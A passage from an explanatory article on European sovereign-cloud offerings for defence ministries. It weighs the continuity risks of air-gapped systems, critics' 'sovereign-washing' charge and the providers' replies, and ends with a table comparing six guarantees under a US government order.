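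When the enemy changes its camouflage, the ministry can retrain the detector on site, since it has the footage, the weights and the accelerators. The language model, however, would stay as it was on the day of the ban. Analysts could still give it new documents to search, but it wouldn't get better at reasoning about them, and an opponent with access to newer models would gain an advantage. A proprietary model installed under licence could stop working when the licence ran out.

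Hardware sets the last limit. If the ministry has 48 accelerators and 5% of the working ones fail each year, it would have about 46 after one year and 41 after three, enough to keep the detector running. Six spares would cover more than two years of failures. The assumed rate could be too low for a cluster that trains around the clock, and the failure of another part, such as a network switch or a power supply, could stop the whole cluster sooner if the ministry had no replacement.

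The ministry has to use these months or years to install a replacement, which it can do only if it has stored its data in formats other software can read. Even in peacetime, the protection means that updates arrive later and the newest models may not be available. When an operation doubles the demand for computing, the ministry also can't use servers in a neighbouring cloud region.

### The reply to "sovereignty washing"

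Critics say these products are sovereign in name only. FOTI's Cori Crider calls them "sovereign-washing" because sanctions would prevent the American companies from updating their software. The Dutch institute Clingendael argues that the products adapt an existing business model to European sensitivities without solving the problems of confidentiality and continuity.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle did not immediately answer Desmarais's questions about their sovereign clouds, but the companies have replied to the charge elsewhere. AWS says that it makes binding commitments and lets outside auditors check them. It also says that it can disclose only data it is technically able to read, and that its own operators cannot read customers' data in many of its core services. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design of the Nitro system, which runs the machines AWS rents out, and confirmed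 that it gives operators no such access. AWS points out that the CLOUD Act can apply to European providers too.

Microsoft answers that different workloads need different degrees of control. Payroll could stay in an ordinary region while targeting moves to disconnected machines. Plattner, who as a regulator has no product to sell, also defends working with American providers. She wants Germany to build up European suppliers while adapting foreign products so that others can run them separately. When heise online asked whether this would entrench dependence on the big providers, she replied "on the contrary", arguing that the BSI gains a deep technical understanding of their systems.

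These are strong replies to the fear that an American administrator will read a ministry's files. They are weaker against Crider's objection about updates after sanctions. The companies' best answers to that objection are Microsoft's code in Switzerland and AWS's replica of its source code, but nobody has publicly shown that either could keep a cloud secure for a year.

### Six guarantees and three tests

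The table compares what a ministry can get from a hyperscaler-run sovereign cloud, mainly under AWS's terms, with what it can get from an air-gapped cloud on its own site, run by its own staff. The last two columns cover the case of an order from the US government.

| Guarantee | Can a contract enforce it? | Can the customer verify it? | Does it survive an order: hyperscaler-run cloud | Does it survive an order: air-gapped cloud |
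|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data stays in the territory | Yes, but AWS excepts binding government orders | Partly; a hidden second copy is hard to rule out | No | Yes, if the ministry controls what leaves the site |
| Processing stays in the territory | Yes, with the same exception | Partly, from logs the provider writes | No | Yes |
| No foreign administrator | Partly; AWS promises staff in the EU, not yet only EU citizens | Partly, through audits and access records | Uncertain; the parent company can put pressure on local managers | Yes |
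| No disclosure to a foreign government | No; providers promise to contest orders | No; a court can keep an order secret | Only for data the provider cannot read | Largely, since the provider holds no data |
| No cut-off | No; Microsoft promises a lawsuit, not a result | Only by a long disconnection test | No | For a time that depends on licences, patches and parts |
| Time to leave | Yes; AWS gives 12 months' notice of closing the region, unless the law requires closure | Yes, by rehearsing a move | No; the notice may shrink to hours | Yes, until the licences or the hardware give out |
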